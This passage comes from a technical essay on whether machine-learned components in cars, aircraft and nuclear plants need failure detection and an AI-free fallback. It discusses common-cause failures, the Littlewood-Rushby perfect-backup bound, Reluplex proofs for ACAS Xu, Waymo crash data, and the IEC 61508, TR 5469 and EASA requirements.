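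One explanation is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1 case in 100 is hard, and each of two channels fails on a tenth of the hard cases and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 cases, and multiplying the two rates predicts one joint failure in a million. But on a hard case, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100, so they actually fail together once in 10,000 cases. In general, if θ₁ and θ₂ are the two channels' chances of failing on a given case, and p₁ and p₂ are the averages of these chances over all cases,

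P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both channels. Engineers rarely know its size.

None of these experiments tested a neural network with a fallback, but road scenes also differ in difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included a pedestrian being thrown under a car's wheels, as in the Cruise crash. They call it naive to claim that two systems fail together with probability 10⁻⁸ because each fails with probability 10⁻⁴. The same objection applies to Mobileye's ε² calculation, which assumes that failures are independent.

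### Fallbacks that break unnoticed

A fallback that is rarely used can break long before anybody needs it. Software does not wear out, but the sensors, brakes and batteries it depends on do. Suppose such hidden faults occur at a rate μ, and engineers test the fallback every T hours and repair any fault they find. After t hours, the probability that the fallback is broken is about μt. Averaged over the whole interval, this gives

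q ≈ μT/2

If a hidden fault occurs in the fallback once in 100,000 hours, testing every 200 hours gives the worked example's q of 10⁻³. Testing the same fallback only once a year raises q to 4.4 percent and the total rate of harm from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The tests also have to cover the right parts. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator HSE, describes a safety valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. With a full test only every four years, when the plant shuts down, its average failure probability is 3.2 percent. Adding a partial test every three months, which checks that the valve can start to close, reduces this to 1.5 percent. More frequent partial tests hardly help, because faults they cannot reveal, such as a failure to close completely, account for 1.4 of the remaining 1.5 percentage points.

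The 61508 Association's pressure system shows a similar effect. If the tests are perfect, the system reduces the risk by a factor of 717. If they reveal only 85 percent of the hidden faults in the valves and 90 percent of those in the pressure sensors, the factor falls to 295.

HSE's rule of thumb is that the test interval multiplied by the rate of real demands should be far below 1. Otherwise, an emergency is likely to reveal the fault before a test does. In the worked example, the component needs its fallback about once in 10,000 hours. A 200-hour test interval therefore gives 0.02, which is acceptable, but a yearly interval gives almost 0.9.

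One benefit of false alarms is that each one tests the fallback while the main component still works. In the example, this happens about every 100 hours. If engineers improve the monitor until false alarms almost disappear, they may have to schedule fallback tests instead.

### A backup that may be perfect

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels. But *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that they can multiply a different pair of numbers if the backup is simple enough that it may contain no dangerous faults.

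Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system does much less and is hard-wired, so it doesn't depend on software.

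Littlewood and Rushby call a backup perfect if no fault in its design will ever make it fail dangerously, however long it is in use. They prove that, on a randomly chosen demand,

P(system fails) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

The system fails only if both channels fail, and the backup can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup contains a fault is fixed by its design, so it doesn't depend on how hard a given demand is. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities without knowing the covariance.

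If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99 percent sure that the backup is perfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000. If they are only 50 percent sure, it is one in 2,000. If they are certain that the backup has some fault, the bound is one in 1,000, the same as with no backup.

This is a strong numerical argument for a simple, verified fallback. If the fallback is simple, engineers can specify what it must do and prove that it does so, which increases confidence that it is perfect. The theorem offers almost no support for a learned fallback, because engineers expect one to make some errors. A learned fallback might still prevent most accidents, but engineers would need other evidence to show how many.

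Shared causes need a separate allowance, C. The bound then becomes approximately

C + P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

Littlewood and Rushby suggest a C of 10⁻⁵, in line with a limit recommended for British civil nuclear plants. The earlier values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻² have a product of 10⁻⁵, so adding C gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both values to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

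C also has to cover dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels. If the main channel fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the backup less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss this dependence in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* as a problem the theorem leaves open.

The result covers faults in design. For simplicity, Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, so even a perfectly designed backup needs regular tests.

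### Detection and false alarms with a perfect monitor

At Sizewell B, the secondary system measures the state of the reactor and can shut it down by itself, so nobody has to detect that the primary system has failed. A limp-home fallback usually needs an alarm to start it, so the theorem applies to it only if the part that may be perfect includes failure detection.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this case separately, for systems such as aircraft that cannot simply shut down. If F is the main component's failure rate, P the probability that its monitor is imperfect, and M the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors, the rate of undetected failures is at most

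M + FP

Here P replaces 1 − c in the earlier calculation. Engineers can use proof and analysis to show that a monitor is probably perfect, whereas they need a very large number of recorded failures to show that its coverage is 99.999 percent. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. With the worked example's F of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the lowest of these values gives 10⁻⁸ per hour. Even if M were zero and the fallback never failed, the component would have to fail a tenth as often to reach 10⁻⁹.

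The risk of false alarms must be assessed separately, because a monitor that never misses a failure may still raise an alarm when nothing has failed. If a false alarm would be very harmful, the monitor's probability of imperfection with respect to false alarms may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶. This requirement is easier to meet if tests show that false alarms are rare, or if the response is mild, such as a warning that prompts pilots to go through a checklist.

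But in Littlewood and Rushby's words, "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really did roll that fast while its pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor triggered a reset, as its designers had specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while.

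Attempts to prevent false alarms can also disable a good warning. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that managed fuel transfer gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest instead monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and would be unlikely to cause false alarms.

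## Admitting a learned component without detection or fallback

The limp-home argument allows a learned component to perform a safety-critical function only if both conditions hold. A single component that is acceptable without them would therefore refute it. In its report to the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard lists three claims that developers could use to justify a system with AI in it:

- The system can tolerate the AI's failures, because none of them creates a hazard.
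- The AI could create a hazard, but other parts of the system, or people supervising it, prevent this.
- The AI could create a hazard, but using it prevents or reduces greater risks.

Only the claim that other parts of the system prevent the hazard resembles the limp-home argument. A system can have several hazards, so its developers may need all three claims. Possible counterexamples to "only if" include tolerance, the comparison of risks, and a mathematical proof that a component meets its requirements.

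### When every output is safe

Suppose a neural network controls an electric heater in a water tank. The heater's highest power is P watts, the room is at temperature T₀, and the tank loses k watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the room. If the water starts out cool, it can never get hotter than

T₀ + P/k

If the heater supplies 2,000 watts, the room is at 20°C and the tank loses 40 watts for each degree above room temperature, the water can't get hotter than 70°C. If the tank can safely hold water at 70°C, nothing the network does can cause overheating, so nobody needs to detect its mistakes.

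Adelard gives similar examples, such as a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow rate, or a robot confined to an area where it cannot cause a hazard. Operators may still monitor the AI's performance, but the safety argument does not depend on this monitoring. With such limits, the AI can even keep learning in service, which Adelard thinks is otherwise infeasible to assure in most cases.

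The limits have to cover every way the outputs could do harm. A cap on the heater's power does not help if the network leaves the heater off in winter and the pipes freeze. If the AI controls several settings, every combination of them must be safe, not just each setting alone. The order of the outputs and how quickly they change can matter too. Adelard warns that AI components can be very sensitive to noise in their inputs, which may make their outputs oscillate. A valve might be safe in every position but cause damaging pressure surges if it opens and closes rapidly.

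Safe limits are also not enough to justify using AI. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would be equally safe within the same limits. Developers still have to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

For many tasks, no useful limits exist. A car must be able to steer left to follow a bend, but steering left at the wrong moment takes it into oncoming traffic. Adelard therefore expects fully autonomous AI to be acceptable only where it has no safety significance or where something external, such as an enclosure, restricts what it can do.

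### Is a limit a fallback in disguise?

A supporter of the limp-home argument could reply that the cap on the valve is the fallback. It contains no AI, and it keeps the system safe when the network asks for too much. If the cap is a piece of software, it even resembles the runtime monitors described earlier. For a requested opening u* and a highest safe opening of u_max, it applies

u = min(u*, u_max)

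This corrects a dangerous command by changing it as little as possible.

A mechanical stop limits the valve at all times, and the network stays in control before and after the valve reaches it. Because the stop doesn't detect anything or take over from anything, it has no false alarms, no delay and no handover that could go wrong. Calling it a fallback would make the term so broad that it also covered every sturdy wall and fuse.

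Another reply is that none of the network's outputs in these examples can lead to harm, so it has no hazardous failures to detect and trivially meets the detection condition. This preserves the rule, but engineers then have to show that no output is dangerous, and they no longer need a monitor.

Bounded outputs therefore show that safety does not always require noticing a failure and taking over. They are consistent with the earlier step in the argument, that safety must not rest on the learned component, because here it rests on the heater's size or the valve's stop. Those parts need looking after too. If a technician replaces the heater with one twice as powerful, the limit rises from 70°C to 120°C, and the water can boil.

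Systems with modest requirements provide a simpler counterexample. Fenn and colleagues consider the most basic aircraft design, in which one learned component does the whole job with no monitor or backup. They think the remaining risk may be acceptable if the safety requirements are minimal, for example because the system's use is very limited. If the requirements are moderate or higher, they think it probably isn't, because engineers have no generally accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components. They mention a 2020 report that claimed to have done so for a safety-critical aviation system, but not enough of the method was published for others to check it.

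### Proving a small network correct

If engineers could prove that a network never gives a dangerous answer, they would not need to detect one. The best-known attempt at such a proof concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which small neural networks can replace a large table. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues note that developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests cannot rule out errors, because the inputs vary continuously and any set of tests leaves gaps between the points it covers.

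There are 45 networks, each for a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at similar heights. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

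To prove a property, the researchers search for an input that violates it. Let D be a set of situations, such as all those in which another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and suppose the network should then advise a strong right turn. The program looks for an x in D with

score of "strong right" at x ≥ score of some other advice at x

If the program shows that no such x exists, the property holds for every situation in D, including those that nobody has tested.

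The search is difficult because of the network's nodes. Each of these networks has 300, and each node calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on

max(0, z)

A node is therefore either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. For any one combination of on and off nodes, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the size of network such methods can handle.

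Katz and colleagues avoid most of these combinations by calculating the range of each node's sum. Suppose a node computes z = 2a − b + 2, where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Then z is always between 1 and 4, so the node is always on and the program can skip the case where it is off. When the program has to try both cases for a node, assuming either one narrows the ranges of the other nodes. In the ACAS Xu networks, trying both cases for about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

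The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
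| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are at very different heights, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| If they are at very different heights and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

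The last result exposed an error in the network, whose advice differed from the original table's for some inputs. The developers planned to retrain the network.

A proof like this is a counterexample to the detection condition, but only in the situations the proof covers. If a network cannot advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, the system doesn't need a monitor for that mistake. The computer that runs the network can still break, but engineers already know how to handle hardware failures.

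### What the proof leaves out

Proving the ten properties does not prove that the aircraft will avoid collisions, because a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in a situation none of them describes. The proof also assumes correct inputs, so it gives no protection if a sensor reports the other aircraft in the wrong place.

The properties can be wrong. When 35 networks failed the worst-score test, the researchers first treated this as a violation but later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice, which could make "clear of conflict" the worst option even when the other aircraft was far away. People have to decide whether a requirement is right, because a proof or counterexample can only show whether a network meets it.

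A smaller gap in the calculation comes from rounding, which the program does to save time. The program regularly checks that the accumulated error is small, but *Reluplex* acknowledges that this does not fully guarantee a correct result. Engineers relying on the proof for an aircraft would need a stricter version.

Engineers could still use the network without proving all of its advice. A hybrid design could follow the network where its advice is proven and use the relevant parts of the original table everywhere else. To choose between them, the system only has to compare five numbers with fixed limits. It doesn't have to detect mistakes, because engineers have already worked out where they are possible. But the table is an AI-free fallback, so the hybrid design supports the limp-home argument's requirement for a fallback, though not its requirement for detectable failures.

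Perception is much harder to verify. Each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network has a physical meaning, so engineers can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles. They have no such definition of a pedestrian in a camera image, so there is no property to prove.

Researchers often prove something weaker, called local robustness. A network is locally robust around an input x if it gives the same answer to every input x′ that satisfies

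‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

This means that no single number in the input changes by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one of the ACAS Xu networks. Around one of them, the advice stayed the same for all changes of up to 0.025, but not for all changes of up to 0.05.

Local robustness protects against tiny changes like those that made AlexNet label a school bus as an ostrich, but it does not show that the original answer was right. If a network classifies a picture of a pedestrian as an empty road, a proof of robustness around that picture shows that the network makes the same mistake on every picture close to it. The proof also covers only pictures close to the ones engineers chose, while a car in service will keep encountering new ones.

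Faster methods let engineers check more networks, but engineers still need a requirement to check them against. Katz and colleagues' method handled 300 nodes, while an earlier one could handle only about 20. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends their approach to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images. For now, proof can replace detection for some small networks that make decisions from a few measurements, but not for a car's pedestrian detector.

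### The argument from lives saved

Comparing risks challenges the limp-home argument more directly. If a learned system causes less harm than the people it would replace, a rule that keeps it out of service leads to more deaths, even if nobody can detect the system's failures. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the American association of state highway safety offices complains that the public expects automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

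Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that compared releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. Releasing them earlier could prevent more harm. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, a system that is 10 percent safer is available now, and one that is 90 percent safer will be available in ten years. Replacing every driver now would save 100 lives over those ten years, and the better system could still replace the first one later.

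This assumes that an early release does not delay the better system. If an early accident caused a backlash that left people doing all the driving for two years after the better system was ready, 180 more people would die in those two years. The early release would then have led to 80 more deaths overall. A backlash is a realistic concern, since a single crash contributed to the end of Uber's driverless programme, and another to the end of Cruise's.

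The comparison must also include the risks of dealing with failures. Adelard lists sparing workers from exposure to radiation among the benefits of AI. But suppose retrieving a stuck robot exposes a worker to 50 times as much radiation as doing the job by hand. The robot then reduces total exposure only if it gets stuck less than once in 50 jobs.

Adelard adds that spreading a job over many machines can limit the damage from any one failure. Several small automated vehicles, for instance, could replace one large vehicle with a driver. This helps less if the vehicles all run the same software, because one fault can then affect all of them.

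### The Waymo crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the largest body of evidence that a system with learned components can be safer than people. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company's rates correspond to these numbers of crashes:

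| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events, which treats the human figures as exact and covers only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, so the real uncertainty is larger. For example, Waymo increased the human figure for all injuries because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

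An independent study reached a similar result over fewer miles. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. At that time, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars, but people often do not report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

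By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio was 0.32, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on very few miles.

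This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the same streets, but it comes nowhere near showing the reliability that aviation requires. At an average of 25 miles an hour, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are about one per 3.6 million hours, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That rate is within the SIL 2 range but nearly 300 times the aviation limit, though these figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

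### Rare crashes

Waymo does not yet report a separate result for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, they would have about six in 271.3 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would average three, but human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time by chance.

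Stricter safety targets take far more driving to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby's target of 100 times better than American drivers would allow about one fatal crash in 10 billion miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence, by testing alone, that cars meet this target would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal crash, or 110 times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) also argues that showing automated cars are safe in many different environments takes billions of miles, though it accepts that they only need to be measurably better than people.

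Waymo's cars accumulate miles quickly, however. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so its cars drove about as far in the next three months as in the whole period of the IIHS study. The added miles have already settled whether the cars are better or worse than people at avoiding crashes with cyclists. The IIHS study recorded only three such crashes, too few to tell. Waymo now reports nine cyclist crashes with injuries, where it would expect 65 with human drivers.

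Some dangerous errors may not appear in crash statistics for years. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo changed its software in 2025, and Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the US road safety regulator was examining whether the change had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

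Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so this error did not affect its crash rate, but it could still kill a child. Supporters of the limp-home argument also worry about this kind of failure, because if a car does not detect that it must stop, nothing triggers its fallback.

### Safer than whom?

The average human driver is a low standard, as the title of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues think the comparison is useful, but they warn that a car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

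The right comparison depends on the decision. If a city wants to know how its streets will change when robotaxis replace a cross-section of ordinary driving, the average driver is the right baseline. If the robotaxis replace sober professional taxi drivers in new cars, that baseline overstates the safety gain. Waymo says no public data allow a direct comparison with taxi drivers. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's participation, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 90 percent fewer than those built from 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study does not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

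Empty cars are another complication, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect in crashes of several companies' driverless cars that were severe enough to compare with human ones. Somebody was injured in 28 percent of these crashes, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap.

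This affects the severity of crashes more than their number. The IIHS result for all crashes does not depend on injuries, and Waymo's airbags open whether or not anybody is in the car. Having fewer people at risk can also be a benefit, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic.

Finally, a good record in one place may not carry over to another. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it. The IIHS researchers say their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, so they are not direct evidence about the next version.

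### These cars have fallbacks too

As level 4 vehicles, Waymo's cars must have a fallback of their own, and they can also ask remote staff for help. Waymo credits this help with part of its ability to expand safely. Its record therefore doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that a learned driver does not need the protection required under the limp-home argument.

In the earlier formula for the rate of harm,

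λ(1 − c) + λcq + φr

crash data reveal only the total. The total could be low because the learned driver rarely makes dangerous mistakes, or because monitors and fallbacks correct most of them. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how often a fallback prevented a crash. They could replay those moments in a simulator with the fallback switched off, although the result would depend on how realistically the simulator's other drivers reacted.

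Waymo's safety record is more of a problem for requiring an AI-free fallback. If Waymo's fallbacks depend on learned perception, as a car's often must to find a safe place to stop, then a system that fails this requirement has still caused far fewer injuries than human drivers do. A supporter of the requirement would have to say either that this system should not be on the road or that the requirement applies only when the safety target is much stricter than human performance. The second position is easier to defend, since crash data can confirm that a car is safer than human drivers but not that it is 100 or 1,000 times safer.

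Waymo uses a safety case to decide, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough. It uses crash data afterwards to check whether that decision was sound. Waymo says that comparing its crash record with that of human drivers is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.

Being safer than people also does not justify leaving out a useful fallback. British operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Adelard applies this standard when comparing risks. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance, an automated car without a fallback injures 20, and the same car with a fallback injures 15. Both versions are much safer than people, but a company that left out an affordable fallback would be responsible for five avoidable injuries.

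The argument from lives saved is strongest when nobody can build a workable fallback, or when the fallback would do more harm than good. The choice is then between using the learned system as it is and keeping the people it would replace. Insisting on a fallback means keeping those people, even if they cause five times as many injuries as the system would.

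## What standards and regulators require

None of the main rules for learned components adopts the limp-home argument in full. Most call for some way to handle failures, but few call for an AI-free fallback, and those few are guidance that developers don't have to follow.

### Which documents bind

EU regulations bind manufacturers directly, and UN vehicle regulations do so in countries that apply them. A standard such as IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer demands it. Guidance is not binding, but ignoring it can be risky. Ladkin explains that standards bodies separate normative clauses, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must fulfil, from informative ones, which only advise. Courts care less about this distinction and may treat either kind as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

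According to the IET, British authorities expect developers to show that a system is safe, normally by following standards, but they can argue from first principles where no standard fits. The IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. The MAA (2025), which regulates British military aviation, treats AI like any other way of developing a system. The resulting system needs assurance to the required level, with enough evidence of the right type. Neither position makes a fallback compulsory, but a developer without one would need stronger evidence for the learned component.

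### From advice against AI to classes of AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates AI "not recommended" for safety functions above SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level, and is neutral at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices. Developers can still use a technique with that rating if they justify it.

The table entry behind this advice is about using AI to correct faults, which is the fallback's job. The advice therefore resembles the last premise of the limp-home argument, that the protection must not use machine learning. But Analog Devices also quotes a more favourable passage from another part of the standard, according to which AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

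A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, DPS, shows part 2 reaching the formal approval stage in May 2026, and Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-5 ED3* gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on part 5. In a draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard covers "class I" software algorithms by itself and "class II" algorithms together with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

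The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which already exist. No known set of methods would reduce the risk of class III technology enough. Deep-learning models usually belong to class II or III.

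TR 5469 combines these classes with "usage levels", which describe how the AI affects safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Can engineers use class III technology? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the running safety system | No known way |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | No known way |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No known way |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | Yes, under existing standards |

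Level D is much like Winther and Fredriksen's design, in which conventional software keeps the plant safe whatever the AI does. It is also the only level at which TR 5469 allows the AI to keep learning during operation.

However, many limp-home designs would not qualify for level D. TR 5469's example of an indirect effect is an AI that changes how often the system needs its safety function, and a neural network whose mistakes trigger the fallback does this. On a strict reading, the design is at level C, where class III technology has no accepted route. Engineers could answer that they have designed the fallback for a network that fails all the time, so the number of mistakes would not matter to the safety case. But a fallback built for constant use may be harder to provide than one for rare emergencies.

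### A backup as one option among several

TR 5469 prefers an architecture that tolerates failures to one that relies on improving the AI alone. It describes three such architectures:

- a monitor switches from the AI to a backup without AI, which may be another controller or simply turning the power off
- a supervisor keeps the AI's actions within limits
- several learned components run side by side, and the system combines or votes on their outputs

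A note adds that "one of them is sufficient". The backup option is closest to the limp-home argument, but even its monitor may use AI if developers can justify its independence from the main system. The supervisor works like the cap on a valve or the command-correcting monitors described earlier. TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits can make the AI behave much like the limiter, leaving little point in using AI.

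The option with several learned components fits least well with the evidence on shared failures. TR 5469 recommends different teams, training data, sensors and hardware, and showing through simulation that the networks have no common-cause failures. The experiments with separately written programs suggest that such measures help but leave many joint failures. Simulation can find some of these, but can't rule out others unless it covers every condition that matters. This option therefore needs more support than the note suggests when the failure target is very low.

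Ladkin criticises a more basic part of TR 5469, its description of AI as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software, so engineers can often check it by existing methods. Ladkin compares this with adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter using a neural network that helped to control the aircraft and kept adapting during flight. The network produced commands to the control surfaces rather than predictions, and a wrong command could cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of such controllers.

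The criticism is convincing for assessments of the network itself, because they could overlook the part that acts, but it is a weaker objection to putting protection around the network. Ladkin writes that any added safety function would have to sit between the adaptive controller and the actuators, where a supervisor that limits commands would normally go.

### Learning assurance

Aviation regulators are developing a way to justify confidence in the learned component itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls it "learning assurance" in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements and work reliably on new inputs.

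Engineers normally trace code back to written requirements and measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that neither method works for neural networks. The numbers inside a network do not correspond to individual requirements. Measuring test coverage is useless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

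Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, so the whole process looks like a W. Its main steps are:

1. Define the conditions in which the component will work, and derive requirements for the data from them.
2. Collect and label the data, check that they represent those conditions, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
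3. Train the model before it enters service, and record which data and settings produced each version.
4. Measure its performance on independent data, and put a limit on how much worse it could be in service.
5. Convert the finished model to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Test the complete system against its original requirements.

The limit in step 4 is called a generalisation bound. A simple version applies if the test examples are independent and come at random from the conditions in service. If a finished network has an error rate of ê on n test examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate e satisfies

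e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a network with a 1 percent error rate in the test could have a true error rate of up to 2.2 percent. Reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million examples. Other formulas require far fewer examples when errors are very rare, as in the earlier case of 30,000 tests without a failure. But none of these formulas can correct for test data that do not represent the conditions in service.

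Learning assurance therefore improves the evidence but does not remove the limits of testing. It can catch unrepresentative data, faulty labels and conversion errors that a count of failure-free hours might miss. Engineers understand conventional flight-control software well enough to argue that it contains no dangerous faults, and learning assurance does not give them that understanding of a trained model.

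### What a backup can make up for

EASA expects that some developers will be unable to meet all its objectives for learning assurance and explainability. Issue 02 asks those developers to decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. They are more likely to need one if the AI has a lot of authority or performs a critical function. The decision also depends on experience in service.

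As one form of protection, EASA's Issue 02 suggests monitoring the AI's output in real time, making the AI system passive when necessary, and recovering through "a traditional backup system". Elsewhere, Issue 02 uses "traditional" for hardware and software that contain no machine-learning model. A monitor combined with such a backup comes close to what the limp-home argument asks for. EASA says developers may have to keep the protection independent of the learned component. But they can also choose other measures, such as letting the user switch off a function whose errors would be distracting.

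The limp-home argument and EASA's scheme differ mainly on when a backup is necessary. Under the limp-home argument, every learned component in a critical role needs one. Under EASA's scheme, a backup can make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, so a developer without such gaps may not need one. A backup cannot replace the safety assessment, which developers must always carry out.

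Issue 02 also has general objectives for handling failures. The system should be able to diagnose a failure, explain to the user what went wrong and suggest a remedy, such as a backup system or a manual procedure. EASA sets no minimum share of failures that the system must detect, so a system might meet the objective for a broken sensor but fail to detect a wrong answer given with high confidence.

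EASA's guidance on speech interfaces shows what the agency expects of a fallback. Stress and cockpit noise can make speech recognition unreliable, so the system should monitor its recognition accuracy. If accuracy falls too low, the system should announce that it is suspending speech and offer another way to communicate, such as a screen or a cursor. EASA considers simply muting the system unacceptable, because the crew still need the information.

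### A limit on criticality

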